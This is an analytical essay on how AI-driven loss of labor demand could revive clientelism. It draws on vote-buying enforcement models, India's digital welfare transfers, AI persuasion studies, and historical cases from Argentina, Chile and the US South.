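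Brokers explain why Coca's case seems at first not to fit the theory, which predicts that leaders who need millions of votes will provide public goods, whereas Matilde gave out medicine as a favour. In many Indian constituencies, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write, a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders need to satisfy only the patrons. They say the same of Chicago under Mayor Daley and of Mexico before 2000. The real winning coalition is then much smaller than the number of voters, and the clients at the bottom get whatever their broker must give them to keep their support.

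Critics have challenged both the evidence and the argument about loyalty in *The Logic of Political Survival*. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the book's statistical method suffers from omitted variable bias, so it may credit coalition size with effects that have other causes. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) shows that the leader's advantage depends on supporters feeling surer of their place under the present leader than under a rival. If they are equally unsure of both, the leader has to match the rival's offer. So a ruler who might replace any general with a machine next year could lose the generals' loyalty.

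Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examined how governments respond to the threat of revolution. Governments that relied on income from oil, minerals or foreign aid, which requires little work from citizens, tended to cut public goods such as freedom of assembly and become more authoritarian. Those without such income provided more public goods and became more democratic. If income from AI had the same effect, governments might respond to threats of revolt with repression, rather than with the pensions and voting rights that earlier generations received.

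### Would owners pay people to be customers?

Carvalho is unconvinced by the usual argument that owners would have to support the public because companies need customers. Carvalho's essay explores what it calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. It assumes that AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, that surveillance makes revolt unlikely, and that the rich live so separately that they lose any sense of obligation to everyone else. Elites would then have no incentive to fund a basic income. They would value the average person only as a consumer, and only until that person's money ran out.

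AI owners could also live well without selling to the public. A family that owns a car factory sells cars to buy food, clothes and other people's services. Carvalho suggests that, with good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make machines that grow its food and clean its house. Alternatively, the richest families could trade only with one another.

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) presents a formal model in which some owners choose a basic income. In the model, people buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has one owner who controls the modern technology for making it. AI replaces all skilled workers, so the middle class disappears and everyone except the owners lives on unskilled wages. The owners control policy and decide how heavily to tax their own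 profits to pay for a basic income.

Suppose each person earns 100, and every good sells for 10 and costs 4 to make. People buy the first ten goods, and the owner of the twelfth sells nothing. Now the government taxes profits at 28 percent and shares out the money. Each person receives 20 and buys twelve goods, and the owner of the twelfth earns about 4.3 per customer after tax. An owner in that position who could dictate policy would choose this basic income. (If the government couldn't collect enough tax, the same owner would rather block AI and keep the skilled workers in their jobs.)

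The owners of the first ten goods would prefer no tax, because it cuts each one's profit per customer from 6 to about 4.3. Together they lose 16.7, while the owners of the eleventh and twelfth goods gain only 8.7. When Saint-Paul lets owners compete by offering money to the policymaker, the sellers of necessities win and the basic income is zero. So the model supports a basic income if a single owner who gains from it is in charge, but it supports Carvalho's conclusion if owners buy influence.

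Even the favourable result depends on people still earning wages. In Saint-Paul's equations, if the unskilled wage is zero, the basic income is zero at any tax rate, because it is funded only from profit on sales to people who would have nothing to spend. More generally, owners as a group can't get rich by giving their customers money. If they hand out 10 and sell a product for 10, they get their money back but are worse off by the 4 it cost to make the product. A single owner can still gain from these transfers because the other owners pay most of the tax.

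The model also leaves out sales between owners. Saint-Paul treats owners' spending as too small to matter and assumes each factory has a tiny fixed cost, so that nobody will run one just to supply other owners. This is reasonable for cars or phones today, but much less so if AI makes small production runs cheap.

Owners might not even have to consume what they sell to each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the Production Web, a scenario in which automated companies buy only from and sell only to one another. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when such an economy could finance itself. Early on, automation draws on workers' savings, so people have something else that owners want. After a point they call "breakaway", the savings from machines and artificial labor cover the cost of further automation. Investors who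 foresee that wages will shrink may rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. Edhan and Hellman give the condition for breakaway but don't claim that any economy is near it.

Companies that do depend on the public may still fail to protect its income. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms whose workers are also their customers. In one illustration, a worker costs 100, an AI system does the same job for 30, and replacing the worker costs the whole industry 35 in lost sales. If there are ten firms, the one that replaces the worker saves 70 and bears only 3.5 of the lost sales. Every firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group, and no voluntary agreement between them holds. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When owners do buy those products, firms over-automate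 less, but they also have less need for ordinary customers.

The owners' location also matters. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), the wages each firm pays help fund purchases from the others, but the fees firms pay for AI leave the region even if residents own the firms. Local shops would want residents to have money to spend, while a distant AI company that collects the fees would have less reason to care whether they do.

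Consumer demand therefore looks like a temporary source of leverage. While people still earn something, companies that sell to the mass market may join them in asking for a basic income, and a government could make all owners contribute. Once wages are gone, Carvalho's argument about demand is stronger. But owners might still pay people in return for votes, public order or help against rivals. AI could also make food and medicine so cheap that b, the cost of the benefit, becomes tiny, and a patron would then have reason to feed even someone who was only slightly useful.

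### Three possible outcomes

Clientelism is likely if people's support is still valuable and whoever pays them can choose who gets the money. For example, two groups of AI owners might back rival parties in elections that still decide who governs, and the winner might be able to decide whose AI dividend continues. Each party would want clients, and people with no other income would find it hard to refuse.

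If people's support is worthless to AI owners, or costs less to replace than to buy, the owners would probably exclude them. They would not demand that people attend rallies, because attendance would not matter to them. The closest precedent Carvalho gives is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule. People excluded in this way might be worse off than Coca, who could at least ask Matilde for help.

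Rights-based provision also requires that citizens' support be valuable, but here rules bind the payer. Everyone who qualifies receives the AI dividend, including people who vote against the government. Voters can enforce the rules by removing politicians who break them, as long as their votes still decide elections. If their support later lost its value, the law might still promise the payment, but voters could no longer enforce that promise and would have to trust the payer to keep it.

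These outcomes could coexist. A party that needs 500,000 votes out of a million might leave its most loyal voters on a legal minimum, offer favours to wavering voters and ignore people who never vote.

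## How is the bargain enforced when the ballot is secret, and would AI make that easier?

In 2004, a nurse in Ukraine promised an elderly hospital patient a wheelchair if he voted for the official presidential candidate. He had planned to vote for the opposition, but he switched. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) mentions the case. The patient could still have chosen the opposition in the voting booth, and the nurse could have kept the wheelchair once the polls had closed. Any party that hopes to hold voters with favours faces the same two problems, including a party that controls who gets an AI dividend. If it can't solve them, votes aren't worth buying, and people without jobs have less to offer a patron.

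### A promise that either side can break

Susan Stokes, a political scientist, treats the exchange as a game between a voter and a party. In its simplest form, each scores 3 if both keep the bargain and 2 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheater scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each side scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does, so a party and a voter who deal with each other only once won't trade, even though both would be better off if they did.

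A party and a voter can trade favours for votes if they expect to keep dealing with each other and the party sometimes finds out how the voter voted. The party can then punish a cheat by never helping that person again. A Peronist organiser in Argentina, asked how she responded when she suspected that someone had taken favours and voted for another party, answered, "He's dead. He died, forever." Voters can punish a party too, and they are wary of one that may not stay. In a working-class neighbourhood of Lima, Peru, an outside party opened a soup kitchen shortly before the 1985 election, and residents correctly predicted that it would disappear after election day.

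Stokes calls this "perverse accountability", because politicians check on voters and punish them, when it should be the other way round.

The following version of the game is simplified, and its numbers are invented. A client receives a benefit b in every period and gives up c each time by voting against her own preference. She values the next period at a fraction d of the present one. If she cheats, the patron catches her with probability p and cuts her off for good. Complying for ever is worth

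V = (b − c) / (1 − d)

to her, and being cut off is worth V0. By cheating she saves c today but risks losing the difference between V and V0 from the next period on. So she complies if

d × p × (V − V0) ≥ c.

Suppose b is 10, c is 2 and d is 0.8, so V is 40. If she would have nothing after being cut off, the patron needs to catch only one cheat in sixteen. The table shows how much this changes with her circumstances.

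| Client's situation | V − V0 | Smallest p that keeps her in line |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 10, nothing if cut off | 40 | 0.0625 |
| Benefit of 10, but 7 per period from elsewhere if cut off | 5 | 0.5 |
| Benefit of 10, but 8 per period from elsewhere if cut off | 0 | None; even perfect surveillance fails |
| Benefit of 100, nothing if cut off | 490 | About 0.005 |

The 7 in the second row has to be something she gets only after losing the benefit, such as help from relatives or a rival party. Money that she would receive either way adds the same amount to V and V0, so it cancels out. It can still protect her, because a bag of food means less to someone who isn't poor. If the benefit were worth only 3 to her, p would again have to be 0.5. (Some experiments have made poor households more secure and observed what happened to their ties with politicians.)

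The last row is closest to a society that lives on an AI dividend. If the payment is all that someone has, a patron who catches one cheat in two hundred can control her vote. Since p is the chance of detection she believes in, a rumour that the government can tell how people vote might be enough.

The patron's promise has a condition too. With Stokes's payoffs, a patron who gains v from a vote in each period, and values the future as the client does, keeps paying only if

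b ≤ d × v.

A patron who breaks the promise saves the benefit b today but loses the client's vote from then on. When d is 0.8, the patron has reason to keep providing a benefit of 10 only while the vote is worth at least 12.5. If AI gave politicians a cheaper way to win, the client could lose her benefit even if she complied faithfully.

In Stokes's original model, V0 is zero and c depends on politics. It is small if the voter is nearly indifferent between the parties, or if the parties offer much the same programme. The party can buy any vote for which c is no more than λ × b, where

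λ = dp / (1 − d + dp).

This rises from 0, when the party learns nothing about votes, towards d as detection becomes certain. Strong opponents won't sell their votes at that price. Loyal supporters can't credibly threaten to vote for the other side, so the party has no reason to pay them. In the model, favours should therefore go to people who are indifferent or mildly opposed.

### How Argentine parties found out

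Argentina had a secret ballot when Stokes did her research, but each party printed its own ballot papers. Voters could pick one up inside the booth or accept one from a party worker beforehand. One organiser said the best time to hand it over was in the taxi to the polling station, because voters then had no time to swap it for another party's.

Party workers also relied on knowing their neighbours. One said you could tell someone had voted against your party if he couldn't look you in the eye on election day. In a 2003 survey of 2,000 people in four provinces, 37 percent thought party workers could find out how a person in their neighbourhood had voted, and 51 percent thought they couldn't.

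Stokes tested the model using an earlier survey of 1,920 voters. She estimated that a poor voter who took a ballot from a party worker had a 13 percent chance of both receiving a gift and saying that it had influenced their vote. The chance was 7 percent for a similar voter who used a ballot from the booth, and 0.2 percent for a wealthy voter. People in smaller towns, where secrets are harder to keep, were also more likely to receive gifts and be swayed by them.

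All this fits the model, though the evidence about ballots is weaker than it looks. The margins of error around the 13 and 7 percent figures overlap, and party workers may have given ballots to people who were going to vote for the party anyway. Stokes doubts that they did, because organisers told her they concentrated on the uncommitted. People also underreport gifts. Only 7 percent of the sample admitted receiving one, but 44 percent said parties gave them out in their neighbourhood.

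As the model implies, the party's greatest admirers got little. Among recipients, 10 percent rated the Peronists "very good", compared with 31 percent of everyone else. But nearly 60 percent of recipients rated them "good", which fits the model badly, because it is unclear why a party with too few bags of food would give them to people who already liked it.

### Chile's new ballot

If patrons depend on seeing how people vote, a reform that hides the vote should weaken them. Chile adopted such a reform in May 1958. Until then, its parties had printed their own ballots, as in Argentina, and a voter who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. The new law replaced these with a single official ballot that listed every party.

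The *inquilinos* had the most to gain. They were labourers who lived on large estates and often inherited their place there. Landlords taught them to sign their names so they could register, then went with them to vote. An inquilino who lost his place had to join the migrant labourers, who were much worse off.

*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why landlords could control votes so effectively. A landlord can't watch every labourer all day, so he pays them more than they could earn elsewhere, and they work hard for fear of losing that pay. The same fear can make them vote as he wants at little extra cost to him. A party therefore buys votes more cheaply from a landlord than from independent farmers one at a time. Likewise, a government that paid everyone an AI dividend, for whatever reason, would already be paying for the thing people feared to lose.

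Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which landowners traditionally supported, fell from 49.1 to 18.8 percent of the vote where inquilinos were numerous relative to registered voters, and from 32.1 to 15.9 percent where they were few. The gap between the two groups of municipalities thus shrank from 17 points to 3, which is hard to explain unless many inquilinos had been voting as their landlords wished. The fall itself is little evidence of landlords' influence, because the right was losing ground everywhere, partly to the rising Christian Democrats. In the province of Colchagua, its share fell from 70.2 to 22.5 percent.

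The average number of votes cast per municipality rose two and a half times between those elections, so new voters may account for some of the change. The pattern mostly held when Baland and Robinson tried several assumptions about who the new voters were, although it was weaker when they let each province follow its own trend, and their results for the 1961 election were less clear. Land prices provide separate evidence, because the reform should have made an estate less valuable if it came with votes that its owner could sell. Bellemare, in *Land and Politics*, describes a follow-up study that found land prices fell by about 26 percent where ties between landlords and inquilinos predominated.

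The ballot reform made voting private, but Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still punish anything done in public, such as joining a union or a demonstration.

### Rewarding what a patron can see

Patrons who can't see how people vote can reward something else, such as turnout. A party that knows who its supporters are can reward them for going to the polls without needing to know how they vote. Nichter has suggested that Argentine parties were often doing this, which would explain why so many recipients already thought well of the Peronists. But voting is compulsory in Argentina, so there should have been fewer supporters who needed a reward to turn out. Turnout is easy to check almost anywhere. Stokes cites research on India, where party agents at polling stations are usually local men who know every voter and can report who came.

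A patron can also reward people for declaring their support. Nichter describes Brazilians who put a candidate's posters on their houses, wear campaign stickers or join rallies. Coca could have voted for anyone, but Matilde would have noticed if Coca had missed the rally. Declaring support is also risky, since someone with the losing candidate's poster on the wall may have trouble getting help from the winner.

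Some patrons get evidence of individual votes. Bardhan mentions voters who photograph their marked ballots with a phone. But he thinks politicians usually settle for a rough idea of how a neighbourhood voted, as in Singapore's housing blocks. In a large neighbourhood, the patron is then unlikely to catch one voter who breaks the bargain, though neighbours who are waiting for a new lift might still punish that voter.

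In *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, Robinson and Verdier (2013) argue that a public job helps to solve both commitment problems because a politician can give it to one person, take it away, and tie the holder's future to the politician's own. Cholo, the activist whose contract needed Matilde's approval every three months, would probably have lost his pay if her side had lost power, so he had a reason to want her to win even if nobody could see his ballot. One vote rarely decides an election, so a job like this probably does more to make people campaign than to change how they vote. And since Cholo did no work for his pay, patrons could keep handing out such jobs after machines had taken over the jobs that involve real work. An AI dividend that ended when its sponsor lost office would work in much the same way.

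Patronage can affect who gets work even when the law guarantees it. India's rural employment scheme promised each household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Bhattacharya, Kar and Nandi (2021), in *Asymmetric networks, clientelism and their impacts*, surveyed 3,454 households in 36 villages in 2013 and recorded who depended on whom for things like loans, regular work and access to officials. They counted a household as a patron if many others depended on it and it did not depend on them in return. Clients of these households were 15 percent more likely than average to have worked under the scheme and got 31 percent more days, or about four more than the average of 14 a year. The survey can't show that the tie to a patron caused the difference, but households with ties to equals, such as friends who helped each other, had no such advantage.

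Most of these methods need brokers, and brokers have interests of their own. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes et al., 2013) uses this to explain why loyal voters receive so much. A party wants its brokers to spend its money on undecided voters, but a broker wants a large following to impress the party, and people who already like the party are the easiest to recruit. The party may tolerate this because the broker has information it lacks. Brokers also have to get along with their neighbours. One Peronist broker with about forty voters and ten bags of food gave the bags to whoever complained most.

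### Could AI find out how people voted?

Stokes suggests that the cost of monitoring is one reason parties buy the votes of the poor and advertise to everyone else. To monitor voters, a party needs someone who lives among them, and a middle-class neighbour would charge more for this than a working-class one. If AI could monitor voters from data for a few cents, parties would no longer have this reason to buy only the votes of the poor.

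Parties already have much of the data. According to Wilkinson (2021), in *Technology and clientelist politics in India*, Indian parties can combine phone numbers, caste, shopping habits, social media activity and records of who receives which benefits. They use this to decide whom to contact and what to say.

Predicting what sort of voter someone is differs from finding out how she voted. Stokes separates a voter's "type", meaning her general leanings, from her action. An AI system that predicts votes from age, street and shopping might be right nine times out of ten, but it would make the same prediction for a particular client whether or not she cheated, because her vote doesn't change any of those facts. Cutting people off based on such predictions would be cruel, and it wouldn't give anyone a reason to comply.

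Mistakes weaken the threat more generally. If the patron wrongly cuts off a share q of loyal clients, the condition becomes

d × (p − q) × (V − V0) ≥ c,

and V is lower too, because loyalty no longer guarantees the benefit. With the same invented numbers as before, a system that caught 15 percent of cheats would be more than enough if it made no mistakes. If it also cut off 10 percent of loyal clients, the left side would come to about 1.1, less than the 2 that a client saves by cheating, and she would vote as she pleased.

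So AI would help a patron most if it could use data that depend on how someone actually voted, such as a message to a friend after the election, a photograph of a ballot or a frank conversation with an AI assistant. AI could also check turnout, attendance at rallies and public statements for a whole country, which no network of brokers could do. There seems to be no published test of whether AI can detect individual votes accurately enough to support a threat, so any estimate of how far it would raise p is a guess. The table above gives one reason not to rely much on that guess. A threat can work on people with no other income even when p is tiny, and it fails on people with a good enough alternative even when p is 1.

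### Paying people without brokers

Phenomenal World's *The Techno-Patrimonial Welfare State* (2024) reports that the Indian government's direct transfers into bank accounts grew from 60 billion rupees to 2.1 trillion, about 25 billion dollars, over a decade of Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) rule. The system had more than a billion registered beneficiaries. Many payments rely on Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to fingerprints and other biometric data. Little of this requires AI, but a government that paid an AI dividend might well use a similar system.

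Wilkinson thinks the technology is weakening clientelism because local brokers and officials have less say over who gets what, and their superiors can check on them. He cites a study of the prime minister's housing scheme in ten states, which found that officials largely followed the formal rules in choosing who got a house. Muslims, who mostly vote against the BJP, were as likely to get one as anyone else. In the state of Telangana, the government used phones to monitor officials rather than voters. It told some officials that it would call farmers to ask whether their payments had arrived, and the share of farmers who never got their money fell by 1.3 percentage points, from 17 percent.

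*Citizen vs Labharthi* (2023), an essay by the policy researcher Yamini Aiyar in the magazine The India Forum, describes a new kind of dependence. She calls the system "techno-patrimonialism", a term she credits to the sociologist Patrick Heller. Patrimonial rule is government through personal loyalty to a ruler. Digital payments let a national leader bypass local intermediaries and appear as the sole provider, with his picture on the scheme. In her account, people become *labharthis*, or beneficiaries, whom officials authenticate in a database or delete from it, and are no longer treated as citizens who can make demands of the state.

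Surveys support her on who gets the credit. In 2014, 22 percent of beneficiaries of the national housing scheme credited the central government, which paid for most of it. By 2019 the figure was 51 percent, and the share who credited local politicians had fallen from 15 to 6 percent. Wilkinson sees the same figures as a sign that leaders now have a reason to make the schemes work. Party organisations keep lists of recipients and contact them to stress the leader's role in providing the benefit. Matilde's followers thanked her personally for things the state had paid for, and a prime minister can now seek the same gratitude from hundreds of millions of people.

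The housing scheme looks programmatic by the contingency test, since people who vote against the government still get houses. Gratitude alone doesn't make it clientelism, and it's unclear whether that gratitude wins elections. In *We already have quasi universal income*, Daniyal asked Aiyar whether cash transfers to women had helped governments win re-election in two Indian states. She said that people who credit a leader for their benefits tend to vote for that leader, but that many things decide an election. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also found little hard evidence that welfare schemes turn into votes.

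India's systems would still be very useful to a patron. The same parties hold lists of who receives benefits and data on how those people probably vote, and the state can remove people from a programme in bulk. In Uttarakhand, auditors found that computerisation had led officials to drop 2.6 million of 12.9 million recipients from a subsidised food scheme. The auditors classed those dropped as ineligible, so this isn't evidence of political punishment. But officials with a database could cut off millions of people without meeting any of them, whereas a broker has to refuse even one neighbour to her face and may give in if she complains.

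A central database could also lower V0. When Villa Paraíso had five brokers, a resident who fell out with one could try another. If every benefit depends on the same identity number, someone who loses access to it may lose them all at once. Wilkinson notes reports of officials refusing benefits to poor Indians because their Aadhaar records were wrongly linked. These were errors, but the people affected had nobody nearby with the power to correct them. He also cites research from West Bengal suggesting that poor people may sometimes do better under brokers than under a formula that officials apply badly. Replacing brokers removes local patrons, but also some of the leeway that clients relied on. Whether it creates a more powerful patron depends on who may change the list and for what reasons.

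### Persuading people instead of paying them

A party that can change people's minds doesn't need to watch how they vote. Bardhan compares two ways rich businessmen might get weaker environmental rules. In the first, they pay taxes, and a friendly politician uses the money to buy poor people's votes. In the second, they give the money to the politician's campaign, which spends it on advertising. The second may be legal, but the poor get nothing from it, so Coca would lose her medicine and receive political messages instead.

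AI is already good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than skilled humans with strong incentives to win, and it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

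Researchers in these studies arranged for people to talk to an AI system, but a campaign would first have to get voters into a conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) count the cost of reaching voters separately from the effect on those reached. Voters may also resent the attempt. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to evaluate different kinds of campaign outreach. People rated outreach worse when it tried to persuade, and also when it used AI.

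A company might try to avoid that resentment by hiding the persuasion inside an ordinary assistant, which would argue against a user's views whenever a political subject came up. Users would find it hard to resist an influence they hadn't noticed. But the assistant would have to argue gently to stay unnoticed, so it might change fewer minds than an open argument would.

Persuasion could also make the bargain easier to enforce. In the enforcement game, c is what a client gives up by voting against her preference. If a chatbot weakened that preference enough to cut c from 2 to 1, the patron would need to catch only about one cheat in thirty-six, instead of one in sixteen. A patron might therefore use persuasion to reduce clients' opposition and the threat of a lost payment to overcome what remains.

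A patron would choose between these mainly on cost, but the existing evidence doesn't show which costs less per vote. The experiments on AI persuasion measure changes in opinion or donations, while studies of clientelism measure what people do over years of dealing with the same patron. To compare the two, researchers would have to offer similar voters either a lasting benefit or a persuasive chatbot and then find out how they voted, which the secret ballot makes difficult for researchers as well as patrons.

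## What happened when earlier populations lost the demand for their labor?

No country has yet lost most of its demand for human work, but some smaller populations have seen much of the demand for their work disappear. Planters in the American South bought machines to pick cotton, rice farmers in Malaysia hired combine harvesters, Argentine industry cut jobs, and in southern Africa the number of workers outgrew the number of jobs. Poor people in each place had relied on someone who wanted their work.

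| Case | What removed the demand for labor | Who had been the patron | What replaced the old tie | What people could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Argentina, 1983–1999 | Industrial decline, then privatisation | Unions inside the Peronist party, in a loose sense | Party brokers with public jobs and food | Votes, and the use of the roads |
| US South, 1930s–1960s | Federal cuts in cotton growing, then mechanical pickers | Planters | Federal welfare, or a new life elsewhere | Very little, since few black southerners could vote |
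| A Malaysian village, from 1976 | Combine harvesters | Larger farmers | Aid controlled by the ruling party | Votes, some planting work and respect |
| Southern Africa, recent decades | Too few jobs for the people who wanted them | Chiefs, and later employers | State grants and help from relatives | Votes |

### Argentina: brokers take over from unions

When Coca was asking Matilde for medicine in the mid-1990s, party offices like Matilde's had only recently become Peronism's main link to the urban poor. Unions had been that link before, as Levitsky (2003) explains in *From Labor Politics to Machine Politics*. When military rule ended in 1983, industrial unions dominated the party in the big cities, paid for most of its election campaign and imposed its presidential candidate. Unionists took more than a quarter of the party's seats in Congress. Many workers got things from politicians through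 their unions, though a union isn't quite a patron, because its strength comes from its members.

By then, industry was already shrinking. Manufacturing employment fell by more than a third between 1970 and 1990, and leading industrial unions lost up to half their members. In 1983 the Peronists lost a presidential election for the first time, after a campaign that offered the middle class very little. But they won twelve governorships and hundreds of town halls, which gave their politicians public jobs to hand out. These politicians no longer needed the unions' money. They hired neighbourhood activists and built their own followings. The payroll of the Buenos Aires city council grew from 1,771 in 1985 to more than 5,000 in 1991, and by then government employees ran nearly all of the party's 400 branches in the city.

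Unionists made up 26 percent of the party's members in the lower house in 1983 (twenty-nine deputies), less than 5 percent in 1995 (six deputies) and 2.5 percent in 2001. Their share of the executive board of the party's national council fell from 37.5 to 12.5 percent between 1983 and 1995, though this exaggerates the change, because the board grew from eight members to thirty-two and the number of unionists on it rose from three to four. Those who reached Congress increasingly owed their seats to party bosses. Of the six union deputies in the mid-1990s, only one consistently voted the way the unions wanted.

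The local branches turned to welfare. In 1997, Levitsky surveyed 112 of them in the capital and two nearby industrial districts, and found that 96 percent provided social assistance, such as food, medical help, legal advice or child care. Party activists also helped run the provincial food programme, which delivered milk, eggs and other basics to nearly 400,000 people through 10,000 block delegates like Lucía.

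Industrial decline doesn't fully explain this, because labor parties elsewhere in Latin America faced it too and changed less. In *Transforming Labor-Based Parties in Latin America* (2001), Levitsky notes that Mexico's ruling party adapted slowly and that internal opposition defeated reformers in Venezuela's Democratic Action. He thinks the Peronists changed so fast because their rules were so weak. By custom, unions could claim a third of the party's candidacies, but the party had never written this into its statutes. When reformers took control in 1987, they replaced the custom with internal elections, which favoured whoever could bring out the most voters, and soon that meant politicians with jobs to give. One group of unions had backed the reformers and assumed it would keep its influence without any formal guarantee. A former member told Levitsky that in the struggle for internal democracy,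 "we forgot all about that."

Argentina's unions lost their place in the Peronist party before the worst of the unemployment. *In the Shadow of the Neoliberal Reforms* (Torre, 2016) puts the jobless rate at 6.9 percent in 1991 and 18.6 percent in 1995. Between those years, the Peronist president Carlos Menem privatised state companies and opened the economy to imports. In a 1997 survey by Levitsky, 70 percent of national union leaders said these reforms had gone too far or should never have happened, compared with 32 percent of the non-unionists on the party's national council. The union leaders were the most likely to object, but they had already lost the power to do so. If this is a guide to AI, workers who want a guarantee should get it in writing while employers and parties still need them.

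Of the 39 national unions in Levitsky's survey, 33 still took part in Peronist politics in 1997. But each bargained separately, so party bosses could keep labor divided by offering a candidacy to the metalworkers in one place and the municipal workers in another. Individual union leaders often benefited even as unions as a whole lost influence.

The handouts' effect on support for the party is less clear. Most poor Peronists stayed loyal through the 1990s, and the Peronist vote was higher and steadier in provinces with many public employees. But many voters were lifelong Peronists, and some credited Menem with ending hyperinflation. Brokers also did not take over everything the unions had done. *Reorganizing Popular Politics*, a study based on surveys in the capitals of Argentina, Chile, Peru and Venezuela, found that poor people had turned from unions to networks of community associations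 and non-governmental organisations.

### What the unemployed won by blocking roads

In Argentina, unemployed people did protest, although researchers used to think that people without jobs hardly ever do. The usual reasons, according to Torre, are that the unemployed are busy looking for work, lose touch with former colleagues, and are ashamed.

The protests began in Cutral-Có and Plaza Huincul, two neighbouring towns in Patagonia that had lived off the state oil company until the government privatised it in 1992. Huge layoffs followed. In June 1996, when the provincial governor suspended plans for a fertiliser plant, as many as 20,000 people came out to block the highway and kept it closed for seven days. The governor promised aid to the poor, but it didn't arrive, so ten months later some of them blocked the road again. One person died in clashes with the police. About 10,000 people then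 came out and forced the police to retreat, and the authorities agreed to provide 1,500 places on Trabajar, a workfare programme that paid the unemployed a small sum for work on local projects.

News of this spread quickly. The leader of one group near Buenos Aires recalled telling the mayor that the group would block the road unless it got Trabajar places too. It got them without blocking anything. The protesters called themselves *piqueteros*, or picketers, a name people could be proud of, unlike "unemployed".

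In *Social policy and collective action*, Garay (2007) credits the workfare programme with leading Argentina's unemployed to organise when the unemployed in so many other places had not. The programme reached only about 8 percent of the unemployed and had no clear rules about who could join or stay on, which gave those left out a common grievance. It also let community associations run projects, which gave the associations a reason to exist. The government negotiated only after these associations had blocked roads and held demonstrations, and in Garay's judgment the resulting cycle of protest and negotiation "dramatically expanded social policy."

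The numbers mostly support her argument. Average monthly enrolment in Trabajar doubled from 62,000 in 1996 to 126,000 in 1997. A new government later cut it to 50,000, then restored places after protesters closed a national highway outside Buenos Aires for six days in June 2000. In 2002, the state began paying about 40 dollars a month to unemployed heads of households with children, and two million households were receiving it by the end of the year. The blockades don't fully explain that programme, since the economy had just collapsed and riots and looting had helped to bring down a president.

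People whose labor nobody wants gain nothing by striking, but they can still put pressure on a government by blocking a road that others need. The government will give in if paying them does it less harm than waiting for them to leave or clearing the road by force. Force can be politically ruinous. In June 2002, police killed two young protesters near a bridge into Buenos Aires, and public anger was so great that President Eduardo Duhalde brought the next election forward.

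The unemployed also had allies. When the government was slow to negotiate over a second highway blockade in November 2000, several unions, led by the truck drivers, threatened a general strike. So part of the protesters' leverage came from people whose labor was still in demand, and that part would disappear if AI replaced the truck drivers as well. Local Peronist bosses also helped, because the cuts had taken away places they used to hand out.

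Activists in the protest groups took attendance at each blockade and gave those who came most often priority for the places the groups won. Torre describes this as a way to stop people from sharing the gains without joining in, and it probably helped participants to see the benefit as something they had earned rather than a politician's favour. Still, Coca would have recognised the arrangement, since anyone who stayed at home risked losing out. Torre cites an ethnographer, Julieta Quirós, who found that many of the unemployed spoke of "being with the piqueteros" rather than being piqueteros, and moved between these groups and the Peronist brokers depending on who could help. Being able to switch must have protected them from both.

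The brokers kept control of most of the money. Torre cites one estimate that governors and mayors, most of them from the governing party, controlled 90 percent of the benefits in the 2002 programme, while organisations of the unemployed distributed only 10 percent.

The movement had faded by 2007. President Néstor Kirchner, who took office in 2003, gave friendly leaders government posts and later refused to negotiate with the rest. Residents of Buenos Aires had grown tired of the disruption, and after a violent protest in July 2004, almost two-thirds of people in one poll opposed the government's policy of not using force against protesters. Above all, the economy recovered. Unemployment fell from 20 percent in 2003 to 8.5 percent in 2007, and many protesters found work. If AI had taken the jobs for good, protesters couldn't have left the movement for work, and it might have lasted longer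 or turned more violent.

### The US South: planters stop needing loyalty

On southern cotton plantations, the employer was the patron. In *The Economics of Paternalism*, a chapter of their 1999 book, the economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie treat "paternalism" and "patron-client relationship" as synonyms. William Collins, who reviewed the book, writes that planters gave poor farm workers protection, credit, and medical and legal help, among other things. Workers gave loyal and reliable labor in return.

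Protection mattered most to black workers, who faced hostile laws and customs. According to a review from the Independent Institute, the patrons came from the same class that created and enforced those laws and customs. A planter could therefore win a family's loyalty by protecting it from dangers that he and his neighbours maintained.

Planters had a business reason for all this, as Alston and Ferrie explain in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (1993). Like Chile's landlords, planters found it expensive to supervise people spread across many fields, and they had to replace anyone who left before the harvest. Workers who feared losing a doctor and credit along with the job needed less supervision and were less likely to leave.

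Suppose, with invented figures, that a planter spends 20 a year on such help. The family values the help at 50 and can't get it elsewhere, so it would lose 50 if he withdrew it. Its loyalty saves him 35 in supervision and turnover, leaving him 15 better off. If the federal government then offers support that replaces 40 of the 50, the family has only 10 to lose, and the planter's help buys much less loyalty. He has a reason to oppose the federal programme even if other people's taxes pay for it. Once he buys a mechanical picker, the help still costs him 20 but no longer saves him anything, and he no longer minds if the government supports the family.

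Alston and Ferrie argue in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985) that southern legislators resisted the early welfare state in the 1930s to keep farm labor cheap and dependent on landlords. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers from both old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. As machines took over the cotton harvest from the 1950s, planters lost their reason for paternalism and, on this account, their representatives stopped opposing federal welfare.

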